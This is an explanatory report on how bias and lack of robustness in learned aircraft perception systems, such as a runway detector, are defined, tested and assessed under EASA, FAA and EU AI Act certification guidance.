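# Bias and lack of robustness in machine-learned perception for aircraft: how they are found, tested and weighed in certification

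## Learned perception in aircraft, and what bias and lack of robustness mean there

Learned perception is the use of machine learning to turn an aircraft's camera images or other sensor data into detections, positions or words that a pilot or flight computer can act on. Engineers train a model, usually a neural network, to do this from examples. Aircraft makers want such models for tasks that nobody has managed to write down as rules, such as picking out a runway among fields, roads and car parks. Before a model can fly in a certified aircraft, an authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to accept the evidence that it is safe enough for its task.

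Two weaknesses make that evidence hard to produce. A model can be wrong more often in some conditions than in others, which engineers loosely call bias. It can also fail when its input changes slightly or conditions become adverse, which they call a lack of robustness, or brittleness. Both terms have several meanings in aviation documents, and an applicant who confuses them may fix the wrong problem.

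### Three systems

The company Daedalean built a runway detector that helps a pilot line up for landing without radio equipment on the ground. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* uses it as a worked example. The detector is meant for light aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day and in good visibility, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera.

A visual traffic detector searches the sky for other aircraft, including gliders and light aircraft that carry no transponder. A distant aircraft may fill only a few pixels. For most of a flight there is nothing to find, so false alarms matter as well as misses.

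A taxiway centreline tracker finds the painted line and estimates how far the aircraft is to one side of it and the aircraft's heading angle relative to the line. EASA lists centreline detection among the perception functions of an experimental Boeing auto-taxi system, which steers, brakes and sets thrust while the crew monitors it. The system's perception also covers speech, because it has to interpret taxi clearances given over the radio.

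The runway detector shows how the parts of such a system work together. Conventional software converts the camera picture to a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional neural network, a type built from small filters that slide across an image, finds the runway, and the software crops the image to that area. The network then estimates the positions of the runway's four corners in the cropped image. Conventional software uses geometry to compute the aircraft's position relative to the runway from these corners, smooths the result over successive frames, and calculates how far the aircraft has drifted from the glide path, vertically and sideways. The cockpit display shows these deviations beside an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, so the pilot can see whether they are in the right place. The system disables its output when it estimates that its uncertainty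 is high or detects an image unlike its training data.

In the version EASA analysed, the network's output goes only to a display, and the pilot flies the aircraft. If a designer connected the same network to an autopilot, a misplaced corner would directly change the aircraft's flight path.

Developers train the network by supervised learning, so people first mark the four corners in every image. A cost function measures the difference between the network's corners and the marked ones in the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to shrink that difference. The developers then use a separate validation set to choose settings, such as the number of layers, and to choose between candidate networks. They measure the finished network's performance on a test set that played no part in these steps. EASA warns that reworking a model after a poor test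 result may invalidate the test set, and the team would then need a new one. Consecutive frames of one landing are nearly identical, so keeping each image in only one set is not enough to separate the sets. Daedalean therefore took account of runways and landings when it split the data, and an independent group created the test set.

### What a wrong output may cost

In aviation, the more harm a failure could do, the less often it is allowed to happen. The European guidance on this for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, appears in the same online text as EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its American counterpart, sets the same limits.

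| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Of the order of 10⁻³ or less (for reference only) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Of the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, crew overloaded, a few serious or fatal injuries | Of the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
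| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the failure over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a fairly rough estimate, which EASA sets out. Historically, operational and airframe causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from aircraft systems. That suggested a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by EASA's account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of that ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely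 that failure is.

The letters in the last column are development assurance levels (DALs), which address mistakes made during development. Probability targets suit parts that break at random, such as a pump or a chip. Software, which does not wear out, fails because someone made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and the mistake will show each time the triggering situation comes up. Nobody can put a credible probability on such a mistake, so the DAL sets how rigorously developers must look for it. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, so developers rely instead on a disciplined process whose rigour depends on the severity of what could go wrong.

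EASA assumes the runway detector can contribute to failures rated up to Hazardous, even with the pilot flying, which normally means DAL B. But EASA also says it will at first accept no learned component containing items at DAL A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation, gives a similar cut-off, at DAL C. The runway detector, the example EASA analysed most fully, would therefore not qualify at first under EASA's rating. An applicant would have to change the design or the permitted use so that a wrong output did less harm.

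### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Airborne software normally follows a standard called DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), and two of its main methods are tracing and structural coverage. For example, a requirement may state that a warning shall sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this into more detailed requirements, write the code, and record the links between them, so that a reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it. They also derive tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code the tests reach. At DAL C, every statement must run at least once. At DAL B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false. At DAL A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision, here the height and the gear position, can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test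 reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there, so coverage helps to expose unintended functions.

Requirements are hard to trace through a neural network. No single weight exists because of a requirement, and a person who reads the weights learns nothing about runways. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the low-level design of such a model as produced by the machine, with no direct trace to functional needs. The requirements are also hard to refine. "Detect the runway" is clear, but nobody can break it down into statements about pixels, which is why the developers turned to examples.

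Full coverage shows that a network's arithmetic ran, but not whether the network can find a runway. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The software that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so it executes practically the same instructions on different numbers whether the picture shows a runway or a maize field.

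It is impossible to test every input. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels holds 786,432 values, and if each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has nearly 1.9 million digits. Almost all of them are noise, but no one has a formula that picks out those a camera could record on approach.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems against the way developers build learned models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. EASA still expects the code that runs a trained network to go through the normal software process. For the behaviour stored in the weights, it proposes "learning assurance", which examines the data, the training and the trained model's performance.

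This shift also complicates the old practice of assigning probabilities to random failures but not to design mistakes. A network can misplace a runway corner even when no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or not, but they also equate its safety with performance at set thresholds and accepted errors, so a "correct" model still gives wrong answers at some permitted rate.

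### What "bias" can mean

When a model is allowed to be wrong at some rate, it matters where its errors occur. Aviation documents discuss this as bias, but they also use that word for several other things.

Data bias is a systematic error in how people collected, sampled, cleaned or labelled the data. EASA defines data as biased when they do not represent the thing under study, and lists the usual causes. The developers may have relied on a single source, or recorded their images with a different camera from the one on the aircraft. Someone cleaning the data may have deleted hard cases, such as frames full of glare, as outliers. Annotators may all place the far corners of the runway a little too near.

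Model bias is a statistician's term. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and asking every version for the position of one corner in one image. The expected squared error of the answers, measured against the human labels, has three parts:

expected squared error = (average answer − true position)² + variance of the answers + noise in the labels

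The difference inside the brackets is the bias. A model too simple for its task has high bias, which engineers call underfitting. A model with high variance overfits. It fits chance patterns in its training set, so its answers vary widely when it is trained on different data. EASA considers convolutional networks to have low bias and higher variance, and says that enough data can remedy the variance.

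Low model bias does not protect against data bias. The imagined samples all come from the same collection process, so if that process never included low sun, a flexible network can fit every sample almost perfectly and still fail on a winter afternoon. An applicant can therefore truthfully report low model bias for a network that a pilot would call badly biased.

The pilot would mean unequal performance, such as a detector that misses more runways in haze than in clear air. Engineers look for it by comparing slices, which are subsets of the test data that share a condition. A gap can appear even when the data are sound. Haze reduces contrast, so a network trained on perfectly balanced images would probably still do worse in it, as people do. Training on more haze images may close the gap, but not if the images themselves lack the needed information. In that case, it may be sensible to prohibit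 using the detector in haze.

EASA deals with unfair bias, which concerns individuals and groups, in an ethics assessment and leaves biased data sets to learning assurance. Unfair bias will seldom be an issue for a runway detector, but it might be for a speech recogniser. If the recogniser misheard controllers with certain accents more often than others, that would be both unequal treatment and a safety defect. EASA's objective on unfair bias covers such a case because it applies to the extent that the bias could harm performance and safety.

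Automation bias is the crew's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, such as the view through the windscreen. The nearest term in EASA's guidance is over-reliance, which goes beyond acceptable reliance because the user can no longer exercise proper oversight. EASA sees this risk even in a tool that only listens to the radio and suggests a frequency for the pilot to confirm. Automation bias makes unequal performance more dangerous. A crew that has seen the runway display be right on two hundred clear approaches will tend to believe it on the first hazy one, where it is more likely to be wrong.

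### Stability, robustness and the misleading average

Stability means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. EASA writes it as a condition on the model f, for two inputs x and x′:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

EASA calls a model stable if, whenever two images differ by less than δ, the detected corners differ by less than ε. The applicant chooses both limits, and δ should reflect disturbances that occur in service, such as sensor noise. EASA also calls a learning algorithm stable if a slightly altered training set leads to much the same model.

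Robustness is acceptable behaviour in adverse, rare or abnormal conditions, including snow, fog and inputs unlike anything in the training data. Stability and robustness do not guarantee each other. A detector that places the runway at the centre of every image is perfectly stable but useless. Another detector might find runways in fog about as often as in clear air, yet its estimates of the runway corners might shift by thirty pixels whenever the sensor noise changes. The distinction is not entirely clear, because EASA classes adversarial inputs under robustness, although many of these are tiny changes to an image designed to disrupt the output.

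Biased data can lead to a brittle model, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. A team collects images for a runway detector mostly around midday, when crews are available and the light is good, so 98% of the images show a runway under a high sun and 2% under a low one. Under a high sun, the asphalt looks darker than the dry grass beside it. With a low sun ahead, the asphalt reflects the glare and looks brighter than the grass. The cost function averages over all images, so getting the 2% right reduces the cost only slightly, and the rule "a dark strip between pale fields" is nearly enough to minimise it.

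A network that has learned this rule lacks robustness because it fails to detect the runway when the sun is low. It is also unstable in a narrow range of sun angles where asphalt and grass look about equally bright, and a slight change in exposure can make the detection appear or vanish. A stability test that added noise to midday images would miss this, since the contrast at midday is strong.

The problem would not show in the accuracy figure either. Suppose the test set holds 5,000 images from the same flying programme. The network is right on 4,851 of the 4,900 high-sun images (99%) and on 60 of the 100 low-sun images (60%), so its overall accuracy is 4,911 out of 5,000, or 98.2%. An operator then uses the same network in the same aircraft on a schedule with many evening arrivals, where a fifth of the images have a low sun. The expected accuracy falls to 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%,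 and the error rate rises almost fivefold, from 1.8% to 8.8%.

Even the lower figure overstates how well the system performs, because the errors occur in consecutive frames. The smoothing filter after the network can discard one bad frame in a good approach, but on a low-sun approach most frames share the same glare and the same wrong contrast. The filter then has few good frames to use, and the pilot may have no guidance, or consistently wrong guidance, for most of the descent.

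## What the regulators ask an applicant to show

Neither EASA nor the FAA yet has a general rule in force on what evidence a learned perception model needs. The most detailed list of demands is Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI (March 2024), the guidance that uses the runway detector as its example. It consists mainly of numbered objectives, many followed by "anticipated means of compliance", which are EASA's suggestions for evidence that could meet the objective. EASA presents the document as an early view of its expectations, not as definitive guidance. Applicants still have good reason to follow it, because EASA can write the objectives into the terms of an individual certification project.

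### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually picture the development of an airborne system as a V. They work down one arm from requirements to design to code, then up the other, testing each level against what they specified on the way down. For machine learning, EASA draws a W. Training produces the design, so the team has to test the trained network before turning it into airborne software, which adds a peak in the middle. The first V ends with a verified "trained model" on the developers' computers, and the second with a verified "inference model", the version that runs on the aircraft. EASA developed the scheme with Daedalean, the maker of the runway detector. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on EASA and Daedalean's second joint project.

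In the objectives, the operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, such as daylight approaches to hard-surface runways. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component and describes its conditions as parameters with ranges and dependencies. Data are complete if they cover every relevant part of the ODD, including rare combinations of conditions. They are representative if they follow the distribution of conditions expected in operation. A generalisation bound is a probabilistic limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error in operation.

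The table lists the objectives most relevant to bias and robustness, in the order they arise in the process. The prefix DA marks objectives on planning and requirements, DM on data management, LM on the learning process, and IMP on implementation.

| Step | Objective | What the applicant should do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to those of the OD. | Both |
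| | DA-04 | Set quality requirements for all data, including completeness, representativeness, labelling and the separation of data sets. | Data bias |
| Data management | DM-07 | Verify the data against those requirements throughout the process. | Data bias |
| Preparing to train | LM-04 | Provide generalisation bounds in numbers. | Error on new inputs |
| Training | LM-07 | Account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing the type of model, and show that the training is reproducible. | Model bias |
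| Checking the trained model | LM-08 | Show that the model's estimated bias and variance meet the limits set before training. | Model bias |
| | LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. | Stability |
| | LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model across the whole ODD. | Stability |
| | LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions. | Robustness |
| | LM-14 | Check the generalisation bounds against the test set. | Error on new inputs |
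| Checking the inference model | IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model. | Stability |
| | IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions. | Robustness |

An ODD includes parameters that a pilot would never list, such as the blur that vibration causes in the camera. It can also be narrower than the OD. For example, an aircraft's landing system might operate in haze while its network is designed only for clear air. The choice of parameters matters for bias because every later check is made against the ODD. If nobody lists the height of the sun, no later check will reveal that low-sun images are missing. EASA therefore wants experts on the aircraft system and experts on the model to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

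The data quality requirements under DA-04 cover where the data came from, how accurate they are, how people labelled them, and whether they could have become corrupted in storage. Two other requirements relate directly to bias. The data must still apply to the period in which the system will be used, which may be in doubt if, for example, airports have since repainted their markings. The data should also reflect relevant differences between users, and EASA gives the example of accents in language applications.

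DM-07 is the main defence against data bias. The team checks that the data are complete, representative, correct and traceable, and that the data sets are independent. EASA warns against justifying the data after the fact, so the team should decide what a statistical check has to achieve before choosing one. The test set should ideally consist of real images, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope.

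Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If 2% of real approaches have a low sun, a representative set of 5,000 images holds 100 of them, which may be too few to include low sun combined with haze and a wet runway. EASA asks for both properties in each of the training, validation and test sets. For completeness, it suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the images in each. It also cites Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a European research project on methods for meeting these objectives, which found that teams must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, much expert judgement.

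Before training starts, the team also chooses measures of model bias, variance, stability and robustness, and sets an acceptable level for each. EASA supplies no numbers because the right level depends on the use, so each applicant has to propose and defend its own. Unless the authority compares these levels, two applicants with similar detectors could meet the same objective with quite different performance.

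In LM-04, EASA asks applicants for numerical generalisation bounds, but concedes that the theoretical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it suggests deriving a bound from the test results, which requires a large test set.

For LM-08, EASA suggests a measure of bias that differs from the statistical one, which involves many trained networks. EASA takes only the network the team has selected and uses its average error on the training data as the bias and the spread of that error as the variance. An average can hide a low-sun failure. EASA also says the team should analyse the training errors to find systematic ones, which should reveal such a failure. But none of the objectives in the table explicitly requires accuracy on each slice. An applicant who reports only averages could satisfy the wording of LM-08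 and miss the kind of bias that matters most to a pilot.

Objectives LM-11 and LM-12 cover both senses of stability. For LM-11, the team varies the training, for example by replacing some images, adding labelling errors or starting from different random weights, and examines how much the resulting model changes. For LM-12, it disturbs the finished model's inputs by amounts the aircraft would meet in operation. These tests must cover the whole ODD, including edge cases, where one parameter has a rare value, and corner cases, where two or more do at once.

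LM-13 covers more than small disturbances. EASA suggests testing the model in snow and fog where these belong to the ODD. It also suggests testing on out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which are unlike the data used to train and test the model, and on adversarial inputs, which are built to make the model fail. EASA considers formal methods promising for this. These methods prove mathematically how a model behaves for every input in some region, but so far they cover only small regions around individual inputs.

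The aircraft will run a slightly different version of the trained model the team has verified. Developers convert the network to another file format, and may round its weights or remove some of them so that it fits the aircraft's processor. If such a change affects the network's behaviour, EASA wants the team to assess it as part of the learning process. After the conversion, the team runs the test set again and repeats the stability and robustness checks under IMP-09 and IMP-10, because a corner estimate that was only just acceptable on the developers' computers may no longer be acceptable after rounding. For IMP-10, EASA suggests edge cases, corner cases and OoD inputs, but not the adversarial inputs it lists for LM-13, so the repeated checks are slightly lighter.

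Two more objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, deal with whether the data and the verification cover the ODD. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps remain within the ODD, and providing it becomes a serious engineering problem as the number of parameters grows. Six parameters with ten values each already produce a million combinations to cover. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, criticizes EASA for specifying properties that an ODD must have without giving developers guidance on its format or on a method for writing one. The criticism is fair, although EASA expects industry standards to supply some of that guidance.

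### How AI level and criticality change the demands

EASA sorts applications by how the system and the human user divide the work. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The runway detector fits Level 1 as long as it only feeds a display. If it were connected to an autopilot that the pilot supervises, it would fit Level 2, even with unchanged weights. The applicant would then also have to address EASA's guidance on human-AI teaming, which covers matters such as how the crew and the system share authority.

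The other criterion is criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. For a highly critical component, EASA expects strict independence between the data sets, while for one of low criticality it may accept a test set that shares some data with the training and validation sets. Criticality also limits which techniques an applicant may use. Generalisation bounds are particularly hard to establish for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA initially restricts its guidance on this technique to components at DAL D, two levels below the DAL B that the runway detector's Hazardous rating would normally require.

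At this stage, EASA states that it will not accept applications for models that keep learning in service, at any level of criticality, and the applicant has to confirm that the system has no such capability. The restriction exists because all the evidence gathered along the W-shaped process concerns one fixed set of weights. If the weights changed during a flight, the test results would no longer describe the model in use. Developers may still improve a model after approval, but they have to retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

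### What binds an applicant, and what is still a draft

The Concept Paper is not binding by itself. EASA can make it binding on a particular applicant through a special condition, a requirement the agency adds when its existing specifications do not cover a novel design. One such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in the guidance and to plan the development accordingly.

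EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The NPA sets out a general framework for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A second proposal is to connect that framework to the rules for aircraft, crews and airports. EASA says the whole rulemaking task may affect regulations ranging from aircrew licensing to air traffic management and aerodromes.

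Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* said the consultation was due to last three months and gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. In the end, comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

The NPA's data provisions appear to stay close to Issue 02. EASA outlined the proposal in Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations would have to define the operational domain and ensure that the training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also have to trace the data, keep the sets independent, control their quality and manage bias. These demands largely match DA-03, DA-04 and DM-07, but the NPA is meant to lead to requirements. EASA's outline is less specific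 on robustness, mentioning verification of performance and robustness, behaviour on data from outside the intended domain, and then monitoring in service against measurable indicators.

EASA may have relaxed its limit on criticality. Issue 02 initially excludes components at DAL A or B, which rules out the runway detector. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone-rules website 120magl, describes the NPA as excluding systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The runway detector is rated Hazardous, one class lower, so it might qualify under the new text. That account is second-hand, and EASA's own summary states only that the framework initially limits criticality. For a company deciding whether to build such a detector, the exact limit may matter more than any of the data objectives.

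The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, has objected to the framework on broader grounds. It argues in the Halldale article that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and it warns against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited authority where safety is at stake. It also considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand its inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, that test would exclude the runway detector, because nobody can follow how its weights turn pixels into runway corners.

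In the same article, EASA says such a system can be acceptable with limits on its authority and criticality, evidence of its performance, and explanations suited to the operator. The two sides disagree about whether evidence of how a system behaves can make up for not understanding how it works inside. EASA's case is fairly strong for a display that the pilot can compare with the view ahead. It is weaker in haze, when the pilot has less to compare the display with and the network is more likely to be wrong.

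The ECA also fears that a system outside its ODD may produce a made-up answer without warning the user. The regulator has much the same aim, since it already asks applicants in Issue 02 to write requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting OoD inputs. It is still unclear how reliably a monitor can do this.

After comments on the NPA had closed, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. These additions hardly affect the runway detector, because it uses neither technique and assists a pilot who is present.

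### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements affect aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. Under the amendment, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. EASA wrote the NPA in response to those requirements.

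The Act's rules on bias cover more than discrimination. In a 2025 presentation, David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, cites the Act's requirement that developers examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, or that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). A shortage of low-sun images in a runway data set would therefore count, although it does not treat any group of people unfairly.

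The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published nine days after the NPA, proposed amending both the Act and the Basic Regulation. It would move the start of the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. Makers of products that the Act covers directly, such as lifts, would gain up to a year. For aircraft makers, the timing depends more on when EASA finishes its own two proposals.

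### The joint industry standard

EASA's guidance leaves many methods to industry standards. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are still drafting the most important one, ARP6983 / ED-324. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, and only models that do not change in service. It applies up to DAL C, and the severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and what evidence they require. It does not cover cybersecurity or human factors, so an applicant would need other guidance on over-reliance.

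The drafting has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE were planning a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The document with supporting information is due six months later. Until both appear, an applicant has to agree with the authority on methods that the standard may later treat differently.

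### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but has no equivalent of EASA's numbered objectives. The FAA wants to use existing aviation requirements and processes as far as possible, begin with uses where a failure would do little harm, and rely on industry standards. It has since held technical meetings, including one in August 2025 where SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft standard. In July 2026, Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance.

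The two authorities classify AI differently. EASA assigns levels according to how people and the system divide decisions and actions, and describes Level 2 as human-AI teaming. In its roadmap, the FAA advises against describing AI in human terms, on the grounds that responsibility always lies with people. It mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA holds that learning AI needs a different form of assurance that continues through service, whereas EASA does not accept such systems for now.

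For the runway detector, which is fixed before use, the practical difference is in planning. A European applicant can work through EASA's objectives from the start, although some methods for meeting them are missing. An American applicant has to agree with the FAA on what evidence will count for its own project. The joint standard could narrow that gap if both authorities recognise it, as they do DO-178C for software, but at first it would apply only to components up to DAL C.

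## Describing the operating conditions and checking that the data cover them

EASA does not prescribe a format for the ODD or a minimum share of it that the data must cover. The applicant has to choose the parameters, their ranges, the cell size and the distribution the data should follow, and the coverage figure depends on all of these choices.

### Writing the ODD of the runway detector

The work starts from the OD, which for Daedalean's runway detector means light aircraft approaching hard-surface runways by day in good visibility. Engineers decide which of these conditions can change the image that reaches the network. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose recording the result in a table adapted from a standard for automated cars. Each row lists a condition, whether it is included or excluded,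 its range, its expected distribution, and the sensor that supplies the value. Some conditions have no sensor. A light aircraft may carry nothing that measures haze, for example, so the developers have to note the visibility while they collect the images.

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "generic landing approach cone" for a similar detector. The cone contains the positions and attitudes of an aircraft on a realistic approach. The table below takes its ODD ranges for distance, glide angle and lateral angle from this paper. All other entries are illustrative.

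| Parameter | OD of the whole system | ODD of the network | Dependence on other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point | 0–3 nautical miles | 0.08–3 nautical miles | No greater than the visibility |
| Glide angle | 2.2°–3.8° | 2.2°–3.8° | None assumed |
| Lateral angle from the centreline | Up to 3° either side | Up to 4° either side | None assumed |
| Sun elevation | Above 0° | Above 0° | Follows from date, time and latitude |
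| Visibility | 3 km or more | 5 km or more | Lower in rain |
| Precipitation | None to moderate rain | None or light rain | Limits visibility |
| Runway surface | Asphalt or concrete, dry or wet | Same | Usually wet in rain |
| Camera blur | Not listed | Up to 2 pixels | Grows with vibration |

When visibility is 4 km, the aircraft may still fly the approach, but the system has to work without the network. For the lateral angle, the ODD range is wider than the OD range. EASA allows this in exceptional cases, because training the network on data slightly outside the OD limits can improve its performance within them.

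The last column rules out combinations that cannot occur. For example, in 5 km visibility the runway cannot be seen from 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 km) away and only comes into view at about 2.7 nautical miles. The sun also never reaches 70° above the horizon in Oslo. If the ODD leaves out such dependencies, it includes conditions that no aircraft will ever meet, and the team may spend effort covering them with data.

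Experts sometimes get the dependencies wrong at first. Cappi and colleagues illustrated their method with LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) found that the original way of sampling the cone produced unrealistic landings. They divided the approach into three segments, each with its own limits. The aircraft may bank by up to 30° between 6,000 and 4,500 metres from the runway, but by only up to 10° in the last segment, from 2,500 to 280 metres. They also extended the ODD to airports with two or more runways, which handle 80% of commercial traffic. The first version had covered only airports with one runway.

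The limits of an ODD can be uncertain even when the numbers that define them are exact. Different image sources place the same runway a few metres apart, so an aircraft position near the edge of the cone may fall inside it according to one source and outside it according to another. Bougacha and colleagues therefore add a margin around the ODD and label runways in that margin separately.

Developers sometimes narrow the ODD to fit the available data. The tool that Cappi and colleagues first used to generate images could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. This is sound if the restriction is also included in the aircraft's operating limits, and they did pass it back to the system level. If it stayed in the data team's documents, pilots would use the detector in conditions it was not designed for.

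The team also has to translate the conditions into properties of images. Engineers can calculate where in the frame a runway may appear by using one matrix to find the position of its corners relative to the camera and a second to project them onto the image. Weather is harder to translate, and Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it as contrast and brightness, with a documented reason for each translation. But haze and an underexposed camera can both lower the contrast, and a network may handle one much better than the other.

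### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Experts can usually give the range of a single parameter, but they may struggle with the dependencies, particularly those that involve the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole ODD from recordings instead. Their method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each recorded condition. The bump has a height of 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. For any new condition x, the heights α₁(x) to α_N(x) of all N bumps combine into one score between 0 and 1:

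α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them, such as 10%. If they know of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, an algorithm narrows the most influential bumps until those conditions score below the threshold.

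Christensen and colleagues tried the method on simulated encounters between aircraft, where they could compare its result with a known ODD. For the part of the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD, but with the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside that ODD. For the part that advises turns, the figure was 46%. These acceptance rates were low because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD.

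The kernel method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. The researchers cut a region out of the climb-and-descend data and measured how many points from it each method wrongly counted as inside. The convex hull included 54.7% of them, while the kernel method included 4.2%. When the researchers marked the region as forbidden, the kernel method included only 0.55%.

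As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, a data-derived ODD reflects where recordings are dense, not where it is safe to operate. It will include a dangerous condition that pilots often meet and exclude a harmless one that nobody recorded. If a runway detector's images come mostly from midday flights, the method would probably produce an ODD that describes the data accurately but leaves out the low sun that pilots face when landing on winter afternoons.

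If a team defines the ODD from its data and then checks whether the data cover the ODD, the check is circular and will nearly always pass. For the runway detector, it makes more sense for experts to set the ranges according to the intended use, and for the team to search recorded flights for dependencies that the experts missed. Christensen and colleagues likewise present their method as supporting expert work, not replacing it.

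### Measuring completeness

The cells, or hypercubes, that EASA suggests for measuring completeness quickly become too numerous to fill. Dividing each of the eight parameters in the table into five bins gives 5⁸, or 390,625, cells. A test set with ten images in each cell would need almost four million.

There are far fewer pairs of values than full combinations. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair can take 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 700. One image covers 28 of these, so at least 25 images are needed, and fewer than fifty well-chosen images can cover them all. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's objective LM-16 anticipates pairwise coverage, so an applicant for certification might argue that covering these 700 combinations is enough.

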